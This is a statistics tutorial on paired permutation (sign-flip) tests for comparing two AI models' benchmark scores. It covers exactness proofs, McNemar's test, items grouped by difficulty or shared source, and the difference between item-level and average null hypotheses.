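# Permutation tests for comparing two AI models on benchmarks whose items differ in difficulty, grouping or order

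## Comparing two models item by item, and what a permutation test computes

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions or tasks used to score AI models. When two models answer the same list, one almost always scores higher. A permutation test is one way to decide whether that lead comes from a difference between the models or from luck. It randomly swaps the two models' labels item by item, recomputes the lead after each round of swaps, and calculates how often the relabelled scores produce a lead at least as large as the real one.

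The test does not assume that scores follow a bell curve, and it works on small samples. A test that swaps the two models' labels only within items requires *within-item exchangeability*, which means that swapping the models' scores on any chosen set of items leaves the joint probability distribution of all the scores unchanged. It does not require *between-item exchangeability*, which means that reordering the items leaves that distribution unchanged. Benchmark items are plainly not interchangeable in this second sense, because some are harder than others, some share a reading passage or a code repository, and a model may answer them in a sequence where one answer affects the next.

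### Scores and paired differences

Models A and B are scored on the same $n$ items. On item $i$, A scores $a_i$ and B scores $b_i$, where a score may be 0 for wrong, 1 for right, or a grade in between. The *paired difference* is $D_i = a_i - b_i$. The mean of the paired differences, $\bar D$, equals A's average score minus B's, which is the gap a leaderboard shows.

Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item removes any effect the item has on both models equally. Suppose A scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on four items, and B scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each model's scores are scattered because the items range from easy to hard, but all four paired differences equal 0.1. Fisher made the same point about field trials in *The Design of Experiments* (1935): "Uniformity is only requisite between the objects whose response is to be contrasted". Two plots of land that receive the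 treatments being compared need to resemble each other, but they don't need to resemble the plots in other pairs.

How much pairing helps depends on how far the models agree about which items are hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the mean difference as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{n},$$

and an analysis that ignores the pairing leaves out the covariance term. If both models' scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third in Miller's example, where the scores carry no sampling noise. Correlations of that size are ordinary. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, compared two different programs for finding grammatical relations on ten sets of items, and nine of the ten correlations fell between 0.29 and 0.53. Among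 variants of a single program, 37 of 40 were 0.5 or higher. When two equally variable scores correlate at 0.5, an analyst who assumes independence overstates the standard error of the difference by 41 percent, and so overlooks real differences.

With right/wrong scores, item difficulty cancels less exactly. If both models get an item right, or both get it wrong, $D_i = 0$. If exactly one model gets it right, the item is a *discordant item* and $D_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Difficulty still affects how often items are discordant, since two models usually both get very easy items right and very hard items wrong.

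All of this assumes a *paired design*, in which both models answer every item. In an *unpaired design*, each model answers different items, so there is no $D_i$. A permutation test then has to shuffle the labels across all the scores, which treats easy and hard items as interchangeable. If A happens to get easier questions, it may lead for that reason alone. Analysts sometimes have to use unpaired methods even when both models answered the same questions, because developers publish only totals. Chandrahas (2026) had this problem in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, with nine models' published accuracies on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

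### What a p-value promises

A *null hypothesis* is a precise version of the claim "there is no difference". The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. An analyst chooses a *level* $\alpha$ in advance, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is $\alpha$ or less.

The test is useful only if it rarely rejects a true null hypothesis. A test is *exact* if, in samples of any size, it rejects a true null at level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. It is *conservative* if it rejects true nulls less often than $\alpha$, and *anti-conservative* if it rejects them more often. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2018) instead uses "exact" only for tests whose rejection rate under a true null equals $\alpha$. The "at most" definition is more practical for benchmarks,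 because right/wrong scores allow only a few possible p-values, so the rate can rarely equal 0.05.

### The sign-flip test

If two models are interchangeable on an item, the scores $(a_i, b_i)$ and $(b_i, a_i)$ are equally likely. Swapping the scores turns $D_i$ into $-D_i$, so the paired permutation test is a *sign-flip test*.

1. Compute the paired differences and the absolute value of their mean, $|\bar D|$.
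2. Pick a pattern of signs $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each $+1$ ("stay") or $-1$ ("swap").
3. Compute $\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i D_i\right|$ for that pattern.
4. Go through all $2^n$ patterns. The two-sided p-value is the share of patterns whose value is at least $|\bar D|$.

A one-sided test, which tests only for a lead by A, drops the absolute values. One of the $2^n$ sign patterns changes nothing, so the p-value can never be zero. Reversing every sign leaves the absolute value unchanged, so the two-sided p-value can never fall below $2/2^n$. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) states this minimum for tests with few units. With four items, as in the example above, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.125, however consistent the lead.

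Ten items have 1,024 patterns and twenty have 1,048,576, about the most that Yeh was willing to enumerate. For accuracy scores, *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives a method that avoids listing every pattern. It builds up the distribution of the flipped sum one item at a time, counting how many patterns reach each total. The program handles 10,000 entries in about a tenth of a second and returns the same p-value as full enumeration.

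Otherwise the usual course is to draw $M$ patterns at random, count those whose value is at least $|\bar D|$, and report

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + M}.$$

The added 1 stands for the observed data. Under the null hypothesis the observed pattern is a random draw like the other $M$, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the $M+1$ values (ties aside), and the formula gives that rank as a fraction of $M+1$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that an analyst who reports count/$M$ instead rejects a true null with probability $(\lfloor M\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(M+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level and the half-brackets mean rounding down. At a level of 0.05, this probability is 2/21, or 9.5 percent, with 20 random patterns and 5.01 percent with 10,000. The excess in the second case is negligible in a single comparison. It matters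 when an analyst compares many models and tightens the threshold to compensate, because the false rejection rate of count/$M$ never drops below $1/(M+1)$, however strict the threshold. The random-sampling algorithm that Zmigrod and colleagues print for comparison leaves out the 1.

Hemerik and Goeman add a condition that Phipson and Smyth omitted, which is that the full set of allowed rearrangements must form a group. For sign flips, this means that applying any two patterns in succession gives another pattern in the set, and that every pattern can be undone by one in the set. The set of all $2^n$ patterns meets this condition, but the set of patterns that flip exactly half of the items does not, so an analyst who samples only from the latter loses the guarantee.

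### Seven items to one

Suppose models A and B answer the same ten items, each scored right or wrong. Only A is right on seven items, only B is right on one, and they tie on the other two. The score differences, A minus B, are seven $+1$s, one $-1$ and two zeros. They sum to 6, so A leads by 60 percentage points.

Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so the 1,024 patterns reduce to $2^8 = 256$ distinct ones, each appearing four times. Of these 256, one makes all eight discordant items favour A, for a sum of 8, and eight make all but one favour A, for a sum of 6. By symmetry, one pattern gives $-8$ and eight give $-6$. The rest give sums between $-4$ and 4. So 18 of the 256 patterns give a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore $18/256 = 0.070$, and A's 60-point lead on ten questions is not significant at the 5 percent level.

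The exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no data, gives the same p-value. It discards the ties and treats each discordant item as a fair coin toss between the models. If $b$ items favour one model and $c$ the other, then under the null hypothesis $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $b + c$ tosses and probability one half. With the eight discordant items in our example, the chance of seven or more heads is $9/256$, and doubling it for the two-sided test gives $18/256$. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact test to compare that model with Llama 3.1 8B.

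This holds whenever the differences are $+1$, $-1$ or 0, because the flipped sum then depends only on how many discordant items favour A after flipping, and random flipping makes that number binomial. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the equivalence for matched-pair experiments and notes that the tied pairs drop out. Adding any number of ties would therefore leave the p-value at 0.070, though it would shrink the gap in percentage points.

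Many programs offer a normal approximation to McNemar's test, which divides $b - c$ by $\sqrt{b + c}$. For a seven-to-one split it gives $6/\sqrt{8} = 2.12$ and a p-value of 0.034, whereas the exact p-value is 0.070. The exact test is conservative. With eight discordant items, the smallest possible two-sided p-values are 0.008, for eight to zero, and 0.070, for seven to one. At level 0.05 the test therefore rejects only when all eight items favor the same model, so it rejects a true null 0.8 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With five or fewer discordant items, it can never reject at that level.

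### From Darwin's maize to language systems

Fisher's book contains the first worked sign-flip test. Charles Darwin had grown 15 pairs of maize plants, one of each pair cross-fertilised and the other self-fertilised, and the height differences summed to 314 eighths of an inch in favour of the cross-fertilised plants. Fisher considered all 32,768 ways of assigning signs to the 15 differences. He found that 863 gave a sum at least that large and 863 gave one at least as far below zero, which together make up 5.267 percent. The ordinary t test, which assumes normally distributed differences, gave just under 5 percent. Fisher offered the count as a check on the t test, not a replacement for it.

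Fisher justified flipping signs by random assignment. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which plant of a pair gets which side of the pot, every disturbance from soil or light has an even chance of helping either plant. Darwin had not done this, and Fisher called it the one flaw in the procedure. Benchmark comparisons also lack random assignment, since nobody tosses a coin to decide which model's name goes on which answer, so the justification for flipping signs has to come from the null hypothesis itself.

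According to *A Chronicle of Permutation Statistical Methods* (Berry and colleagues, 2014), Eden and Yates used a random sample of permutations in a study of wheat shoots in the early 1930s, and E. J. G. Pitman published permutation versions of the two-sample test, the correlation test and the analysis of variance in 1937 and 1938. Quinn McNemar published his paper on correlated proportions in 1947. Eric Noreen's 1989 book on computer-intensive testing described the shuffling procedure, including the added 1, that Yeh later applied to language systems.

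Yeh's data can also be used to check the equivalence with McNemar's test. One method found 28 relations that the other missed, and missed 6 that the other found. In 1,048,576 random shuffles, 96 gave a gap at least that large in the same direction, for a one-sided p-value of 0.00009. The binomial calculation for 28 against 6 gives 0.0001.

### Difficulty, shared sources and order

The ten items in the example had no features. Real items do, and three of them bear on the test.

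Benchmark builders often sort items into *strata*, groups fixed before the comparison, such as "easy" and "hard". Suppose two equally able models each answer easy items correctly 90 percent of the time, medium ones 50 percent and hard ones 10 percent, independently of each other. Easy and hard items are then each discordant with probability 0.18, and medium items with probability 0.5. A discordant item of any difficulty is as likely to favour A as B, so unequal difficulty alone does not invalidate a paired test. A *restricted permutation test*, which exchanges scores only within strata, matters more when the analyst shuffles scores across items.

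Items may also come in *clusters* whose results move together because they share a passage, a template or a code repository. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages by Miller's count. Suppose A's seven wins in the example all concern one passage, which B misread. Those seven differences are then a single event, so a valid test flips all seven signs together. Only four patterns remain, with sums of 6, 8, $-6$ and $-8$. All are at least as far from zero as the observed 6, so the p-value rises from 0.070 to 1. In *FDE-Bench*, a benchmark of 136 software-deployment tasks, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) group related tasks into 14 families and flip the signs within each family together, which gives 16,384 patterns.

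Results can also depend on the order in which items are run. An agent may carry notes from one task to the next, or a provider's server may start cutting off B's answers halfway through a run, so that B loses the last five items in a row. Yeh illustrates the effect with coins. Five fair, independent tosses all land on a given side with probability 1/32, but such runs are more common if each toss tends to match the one before. Yeh treated all the tests in the paper, including the shuffling test, as assuming that items are independent, and left the problem of dependent items open. The sign-flip test can use a weaker assumption. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* requires only that the joint distribution of the differences stay the same under any choice of sign flips. The sizes of the differences may be related across items, as long as knowing which model won one item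 doesn't help predict which won another.

### Two meanings of "no difference"

That condition on sign flips follows from the *item-level null*, under which the two models are interchangeable on every item. Swapping their scores on any set of items then leaves the joint distribution of scores unchanged, so the sign-flip test is exact. The *average null* is weaker and requires only that the models' expected scores be equal on average over the benchmark. Suppose A solves 80 percent of algebra problems and 60 percent of geometry problems, B does the reverse, and the benchmark contains equal numbers of each. The average null is true, but the item-level null is false. A difference between models that varies across items is called a *model-by-item interaction*.

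Statisticians call the two hypotheses the sharp (or strong) null and the weak null. Fisher moved from one to the other when he introduced the test. He wrote that the most general null hypothesis for Darwin's maize was that the two long-run average heights are equal, then tested the narrower claim that both sets of plants came from the same population. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, states a hypothesis about the mean difference and says this implies that the differences are symmetric around zero, but a zero mean does not imply symmetry. Suppose A beats B by 0.1 on 90 percent of items and loses by 0.9 on the rest, and a benchmark draws ten of these items at random. The expected difference is zero, yet in 35 percent of such benchmarks all ten differences are $+0.1$, and the sign-flip test then gives a p-value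 of $2/1024$, or about 0.002.

So whether the p-value is exact depends on which null the analyst means. For the average null, the type of score also matters. In *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) prove that McNemar's exact test controls false rejections of the average null when outcomes are yes or no and a coin toss assigns the treatment within each pair. They also give an example with graded outcomes in which a randomization test is anti-conservative.

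## Proofs: why unequal difficulty alone does not break the paired test

Under the item-level null, the sign-flip test is exact, however much the items differ in difficulty. Fisher used the test in 1935 without an explicit proof, as *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) notes. The usual proof of exactness goes back to Hoeffding's *The Large-Sample Power of Tests Based on Permutations of Observations* (1952). That paper is mainly about how well such tests detect real differences in large samples, but it covers general groups of transformations, including sign flips.

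### The randomization hypothesis

The proof rests on one property of the data, which Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, call the *randomization hypothesis*. Let $X$ stand for all the data and let $G$ be a finite group of transformations of the data. The randomization hypothesis holds if, whenever the null is true,

$$gX \overset{d}{=} X \quad \text{for every } g \in G,$$

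where the sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same probability distribution as". A transformation may change the actual numbers. It must not change how probable each possible set of numbers is.

In a paired comparison, $X$ is the list of $n$ score pairs, and each $g$ is a pattern of $n$ signs that swaps the two models' scores on every item marked $-1$. For this group of $2^n$ patterns, the randomization hypothesis is the same as the item-level null.

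### Hoeffding's proof, step by step

Let $T$ be any statistic whose large values are evidence against the null, such as $|\bar D|$, and let $M$ be the number of patterns in the group. Ritzwoller and colleagues give roughly this proof.

1. For data $x$, compute $T(gx)$ for all $M$ patterns and sort the values from smallest to largest. Let $k = M - \lfloor M\alpha \rfloor$, and take the $k$-th value, $T^{(k)}(x)$, as the threshold.
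2. Count the values above the threshold, $M^+(x)$, and the values equal to it, $M^0(x)$.
3. Reject the null if $T(x)$ is above the threshold. If $T(x)$ equals the threshold, reject with probability $a(x) = (M\alpha - M^+(x))/M^0(x)$. Otherwise do not reject. Write $\phi(x)$ for the resulting probability of rejection, which is 1, $a(x)$ or 0.
4. Apply the same rule to each of the $M$ relabelled datasets $gx$. Because $G$ is a group, relabelling $gx$ in every allowed way gives the same collection of datasets as relabelling $x$ in every allowed way. All $M$ datasets therefore share one threshold and one value of $a$, and their rejection probabilities add up to $M^+(x) + a(x)M^0(x) = M\alpha$.
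5. The sum is $M\alpha$ for every possible $x$, so it is also $M\alpha$ on average: $\sum_{g} E[\phi(gX)] = M\alpha$.
6. Under the null, $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$, so each of the $M$ terms equals $E[\phi(X)]$. Hence $E[\phi(X)] = \alpha$.

Only step 6 uses the null hypothesis, and no step uses the number of items, the shape of the score distribution or any similarity between items.

The ten-item example, in which A won seven discordant items and B won one, shows how Hoeffding's test handles ties at the threshold. Of the 256 distinct sign patterns, 2 give an absolute sum of 8, 16 give 6 and 238 give something smaller. At level 0.05, $M\alpha$ is 12.8, so $k$ is 244 and the threshold is 6. Two values lie above the threshold and sixteen equal it, so $a = (12.8 - 2)/16 = 0.675$. The test always rejects after an eight-to-zero split and rejects after a seven-to-one split with probability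 0.675. Its probability of rejecting a true null is therefore $(2 + 16 \times 0.675)/256 = 0.05$.

Few people would let a random draw settle which model is better, and Hemerik and Goeman remark that the randomized version is less reproducible. The ordinary test leaves out the draw and rejects only when $T(x)$ is above the threshold. This can only lower the rejection probability, so the false rejection rate is at most $\alpha$. The statistic is above the threshold exactly when no more than $\lfloor M\alpha \rfloor$ of the $M$ values are as large as $T(x)$, which is the same as saying that

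$$\hat p = \frac{\#\{g \in G : T(gx) \ge T(x)\}}{M} \le \alpha.$$

That is the usual permutation p-value. It counts every tie against rejection, so ties can make it conservative, as in the ten-item example, but never anti-conservative.

Step 4 depends on the swap patterns forming a group. Suppose two items are always discordant, and an analyst uses only three patterns: change nothing, swap the first item, and swap the second. This set is not a group, because applying the two swaps in succession swaps both items, and the set lacks that pattern. If one model wins both items, its lead of 2 falls to 0 after either swap, so the p-value is 1/3. Under the null, with the items independent, one model wins both items half the time, so a test at level 1/3 rejects a true null with probability 1/2. Including the missing pattern raises the p-value to 1/2 and makes the test valid. Dutz and Zhang (2025),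 in *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples*, show that for invertible transformations, step 4 works for every statistic only if the set is a group.

### Easy items, hard items and symmetric differences

It remains to check that items of unequal difficulty can satisfy the randomization hypothesis. Suppose both models solve item $i$ with the same probability $p_i$, independently of each other and of the other items. A alone is right with probability $p_i(1-p_i)$, and B alone is right with probability $(1-p_i)p_i$. So

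$$P(D_i = 1) = P(D_i = -1) = p_i(1-p_i),$$

whatever $p_i$ is. For an easy, a medium and a hard item this gives:

| Chance that each model is right | $D_i = +1$ | $D_i = 0$ | $D_i = -1$ | Variance of $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.905 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.905 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |

The two models' scores differ half the time on the medium item and less than one time in ten on each of the other two, but the distribution of the score difference in every row is symmetric about zero.

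If the three items form one benchmark, in the order of the table, the probability that A alone is right on all three is $0.0475 \times 0.25 \times 0.0475 = 0.00056$. The other seven ways of dividing three wins between the models have the same probability, because changing the sign of an item's difference does not change its factor in the product. Changing signs also preserves the probability of any outcome with ties. Swapping the models' labels therefore does not change the joint distribution.

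Reordering the items can change the probability of an outcome. The outcome "A wins the second item, the others tie" has probability $0.905 \times 0.25 \times 0.905 = 0.205$. Swapping the first two differences gives "A wins the first item, the others tie", which has probability $0.0475 \times 0.5 \times 0.905 = 0.021$, about a tenth as large. In this example, scores are exchangeable within items but not between them. This does not affect the sign-flip test because it never moves a score from one item to another.

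The two models need not be independent of each other either. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, which produces more ties. The difference $D_i$ stays symmetric as long as "only A is right" and "only B is right" are equally likely. For graded scores, it is enough that the score pairs $(u, v)$ and $(v, u)$ are equally likely on every item.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, uses the same argument with sets of six instead of pairs. Each set contains six variants of one profile, and the statistical model for the scores is the sum of a profile effect, a variant effect and random noise. If the variants make no difference, the six scores are exchangeable because they share the same profile effect. Shuffling scores within each set then gives an exact test, even when the profiles differ widely. In a comparison of two models on the same benchmark,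 item difficulty corresponds to the profile effect.

### What has to be exchangeable

The paired test does not assume that benchmark items are exchangeable. It is easy to conclude otherwise from the common statement that permutation tests require exchangeable data. *Multi-level block permutation*, a paper on methods for brain imaging, introduces the tests that way, though it goes on to describe shuffling and sign-flipping within blocks.

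Unequal difficulty does violate the assumption behind tests that shuffle all the scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents the permutation test as a test of invariance under every reordering of the observations. Exchangeable observations must all have the same distribution, so a list of scores from items of difficulty 0.95 and 0.05 is not exchangeable. But the sign-flip test needs invariance only under the reorderings it uses. For ten items with two scores each, it uses 1,024 of the $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible reorderings.

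*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives separate conditions for shuffling observations and for flipping their signs. Shuffling requires *exchangeable errors*, where an error is the random part of an observation, and these must have equal variances. Flipping signs requires *independent and symmetric errors*, whose variances can differ. The paired differences in the table have variances of 0.095 and 0.5, so they meet the condition for flipping but not the one for shuffling.

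The paired test requires independence, which unequal difficulty does not violate but correlation between items does. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* criticizes sign-flip tests for ignoring the correlation between results from different folds of a dataset.

Some recent work on language models states the condition correctly. Chandrahas describes the null as the two models being exchangeable on a given item. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares people's stances after a belief update with the stances a model simulated for them, and assumes only that the two stances in a pair are exchangeable.

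In Zmigrod and colleagues' test, each system has one entry per item. The null hypothesis is that the entries are independent of the system labels, so knowing which system produced an entry gives no information about its quality, and there is no reason to prefer one system to the other. The test swaps entries at random within items, as the sign-flip test does.

Those swaps require slightly more than the verbal hypothesis, if that hypothesis is only about individual scores. Suppose that on some item the scores of A and B are (0, 0.5), (0.5, 1) or (1, 0), with equal probability. Each model scores 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, so knowing which model produced a score doesn't help to predict it. But B wins by 0.5 with probability 2/3 and loses by 1 with probability 1/3, so $D_i$ is not symmetric and the sign-flip test is not guaranteed to be valid. This cannot happen if the models' scores are independent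 of each other given the item. It also cannot happen with right/wrong scores, because if both models are equally likely to be right, "only A" and "only B" are equally likely too.

### Strata and weights

Because swaps stay within items, they also stay within any set of items, so restricting them to difficulty strata changes nothing. If four items are easy and six are hard, the easy items have $2^4 = 16$ sign patterns and the hard items have $2^6 = 64$, which combine to give the same 1,024 patterns as before. With the same statistic, the p-value is also the same. The restriction would have an effect only if the analyst also fixed how many items to swap in each stratum, and the allowed swaps would then generally no longer form a group.

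The analyst can instead account for difficulty in the test statistic. Hoeffding's proof works for any $T$, so the analyst may weight strata in any way that does not depend on which model produced which score. Suppose the seven-to-one example has six easy items and four hard ones. A wins all four hard items. On the easy items, A wins three, B wins one and two are ties. The benchmark's headline score is the plain average of the two stratum means, so A leads by $2/6$ on easy items, by 1 on hard items and by 0.667 overall. Of the 256 distinct patterns, 10 give a weighted lead at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.039. This is lower than the unweighted p-value of 0.070 because B's only win came on an easy item, which carries less weight than a hard one.

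Each p-value is exact under the item-level null, but the smaller of the two, chosen after seeing both, is not. To use both, an analyst can take the smaller p-value as the test statistic, recompute it for every sign pattern, and find the fraction of patterns that give a value no larger than the observed one. Hoeffding's proof also covers this procedure, with small values of the statistic counted as extreme instead of large ones.

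An exact test is still useless if shuffling cannot change its statistic. *AgentFairBench* gives the example of the gap between the highest and lowest score in each matched set. Shuffling the scores within a set leaves that gap unchanged, so the test returns a p-value of 1 whether or not there is a real difference. For two models, the same mistake would be to use the mean of $|D_i|$, which no sign flip can change.

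### Exact p-values for F1

Some scores are not averages over items at all. The F1 score, common in tasks such as tagging and information extraction, is

$$F_1 = \frac{\text{tp}}{\text{tp} + \tfrac12\,\text{in}},$$

where tp is the number of true positives and in is the number of incorrect predictions, both summed over the whole benchmark. One item's effect on F1 depends on what the system did on all the others. The test remains exact, since any statistic will do, but the quick method of adding up per-item differences is not available.

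Zmigrod and colleagues deal with this through what they call structured test statistics. In the simplest case, which includes accuracy differences, each item contributes an integer and the statistic is a function of their sum. Computing the distribution of the sum one item at a time takes time proportional to $GN^2$, where $N$ is the number of items and $G$ measures the range of one item's contribution. A faster version recursively splits the items into halves and combines the results with a fast Fourier transform, which brings the time close to proportional to $GN$.

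Both versions were timed on simulated outputs with the accuracy and sentence lengths of a real part-of-speech tagger. The faster version ran 3 to 30 times as fast as random sampling, depending on whether the sampler drew 5,000 patterns or as many as 40,000.

For F1, the program in the appendix to their paper tracks four totals: true positives and incorrect predictions for each system. Suppose that on one sentence A has 3 true positives and 1 incorrect prediction, and B has 1 and 2. The sentence contributes (3, 1, 1, 2) if its entries stay and (1, 2, 3, 1) if they swap. The program finds the joint distribution of the four totals, computes the F1 difference for each possible combination and adds up the probabilities of the combinations whose difference is at least as extreme as the observed one.

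The running time grows roughly with $(GN)^4$, which is impractical for most benchmarks. But a swap doesn't change the two systems' combined number of true positives or their combined number of incorrect predictions, so A's two totals determine B's. A program that tracks only A's totals takes time that grows roughly with $(GN)^2$. Even this may be slow on large benchmarks, but random sampling with the added 1 keeps the same guarantee.

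### Right/wrong scores on randomly drawn items

So far the null has been that the models are interchangeable on every item. Many analysts have a weaker null in mind. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021), for instance, explains the permutation test by saying that the two models' mean accuracies are equal under the null, so exchanging their outputs should not change the means. Hoeffding's proof needs more than equal means, because step 6 requires the whole distribution to stay the same. Equal means are enough, though, in an important case.

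Suppose the items are independent random draws from one population, and each model gets each item either right or wrong. A's accuracy in the population is the probability that both models are right plus the probability that only A is. B's accuracy is the probability that both are right plus the probability that only B is. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$E[D_i] = P(\text{only A right}) - P(\text{only B right}).$$

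If the two accuracies are equal, the two probabilities on the right-hand side are also equal, so $D_i$ is as likely to be $+1$ as $-1$ and its distribution is symmetric about zero. Because the draws are independent, flipping any set of signs leaves the joint distribution of the differences unchanged. The randomization hypothesis therefore holds, and the sign-flip test of $\bar D$ is exact for the average null.

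In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this fact to test whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has damaged it. They use a one-sided form of McNemar's exact test, since only a loss of accuracy matters to them. When they compressed part of the working memory and the attention computation of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points over several datasets (p = 0.000017).

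The example in which A solves 80 percent of algebra and 60 percent of geometry problems, and B the reverse, shows why the random draw matters. If the models answer independently, only A is right on an algebra problem with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, and only B with probability $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. On a geometry problem the two probabilities are swapped. If each item is equally likely to come from either subject, both probabilities average 0.22, so the score difference on a randomly drawn item is symmetric even though it is not symmetric within either subject.

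This result has more premises than the one for the item-level null:

- **One answer per item from each model.** The answer may itself be random, since Kübler and colleagues treat that randomness as part of the draw. But if the analyst asks every question twice and averages, $D_i$ can take five values, and a mean of zero no longer implies symmetry. Dutz and Zhang prove that once independent observations can take more than four values, no randomization test is exact for every distribution with mean zero.
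- **Independent draws from one population.** A benchmark of questions in groups that share a passage does not meet this condition, and neither does a fixed list of questions on which only the models' answers are random.
- **No fixed quotas per stratum.** If the benchmark must contain exactly five algebra and five geometry problems, the subject of each item is no longer random. An algebra item then favours A by 0.32 to 0.12, and the argument from symmetry fails.

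Under the item-level null, the analyst may weight strata in any way. Here the choice of statistic is also narrower, because it may use the differences $D_i$ but not the subject of each item. A test that gave algebra twice the weight of geometry would tend to show A ahead, even though the two models are equally accurate in the population.

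## Proofs: when the hypothesis is only that average scores are equal

For right/wrong scores on items drawn at random from one population, the sign-flip test is exact even when the null hypothesis is only that the two models have equal average scores. This guarantee no longer holds with a fixed item list, quotas per stratum or graded scores. The test may then reject a true null hypothesis too rarely or far too often, depending on how the items were chosen and how the scores are distributed.

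### Why evaluators ask about averages

A leaderboard ranks models by average score, and a buyer comparing two models wants the one that will do better overall, without expecting it to be better at everything. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, by Wu and Ding (2018), makes the same point about social science, where researchers often want to know whether a treatment works on average and need a test that allows for effects that differ from person to person.

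The item-level null is also hard to believe, because two models with different training are unlikely to have identical chances on every item. Ritzwoller and colleagues cite the statistician John Tukey, who argued that any two treatments differ in some decimal place, so the useful question is whether the data show the direction of the difference. An evaluator who rejects the item-level null learns that the models differ on some items, perhaps in opposite directions. To say that A is better, the evaluator needs a test that rarely rejects when the averages are equal.

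Hoeffding's proof does not supply one in general, because equal averages do not ensure that flipping signs leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

### The spread of the flipped scores

What the test does in large samples depends on two variances. Write $\mu_i$ for the expected value of $D_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for its variance, and suppose that the item list is fixed and the results are independent across items. The average null says that the $\mu_i$ sum to zero. If the evaluator could run both models on the same items again and again, the summed difference would vary around zero with variance

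$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i D_i\Big) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 .$$

The test does not know this variance. It judges the observed sum against the flipped sums $\sum_i s_i D_i$, where each sign $s_i$ is a fair coin toss. Given the data, these have mean zero and variance $\sum_i D_i^2$, because the signs are independent and $s_i^2 = 1$. The expected value of that variance is

$$\sum_i E[D_i^2] = \sum_i \left(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\right).$$

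So the flipped sums have a larger variance than the real one, by $\sum_i \mu_i^2$. Difficulty that affects both models equally leaves every $\mu_i$ at zero, so only a model-by-item interaction contributes to this excess.

With many items, none of which dominates the total, both distributions are close to normal. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level then rejects when the observed sum is more than 1.96 flipped standard deviations from zero. Measured in real standard deviations, the threshold is $1.96R$, where

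$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2)}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}} \ge 1 .$$

Under the average null, the test is therefore conservative in large samples whenever the list of items is fixed and the models' expected scores differ on a substantial share of them.

### A benchmark with easy and hard items

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. Model A solves 90 percent of the easy items and 20 percent of the hard ones, while model B solves 60 percent and 50 percent. Both average 55 percent, so the average null is true. If the models answer independently and all items in a stratum are alike, the differences between their scores behave as follows.

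| Items | Only A right | Only B right | Mean of $D_i$ | $E[D_i^2]$ | Variance of $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The ratio $R$ is $\sqrt{0.46/0.37} = 1.115$, which moves the threshold from 1.96 to 2.19 real standard deviations. A normal variable lands that far from zero about 2.9 percent of the time, so a nominal 5 percent test rejects at about that rate. The actual rate is somewhat lower because right/wrong scores allow only a few p-values.

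On the easy items, A will win about 36 times and B about 6 times, and this imbalance recurs in every run. The flips treat each of those 42 discordant items as a coin toss, and do the same with the hard items, where B dominates just as reliably. The flipped lead therefore varies more than the real lead, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points compared with 4.3. If A solved every easy item and no hard ones, and B did the reverse, the real lead would be exactly zero in every run and the test would never reject.

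The data in this example violate the item-level null even though the false rejection rate is low. If the evaluator flipped the same signs but used A's lead on easy items minus its lead on hard items as the statistic, the expected value would be 0.6, more than six times the statistic's standard deviation under sign flipping. That test would almost always reject, and correctly, because the models differ item by item, but it would not show which one has the higher average.

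### Random draws and fixed quotas

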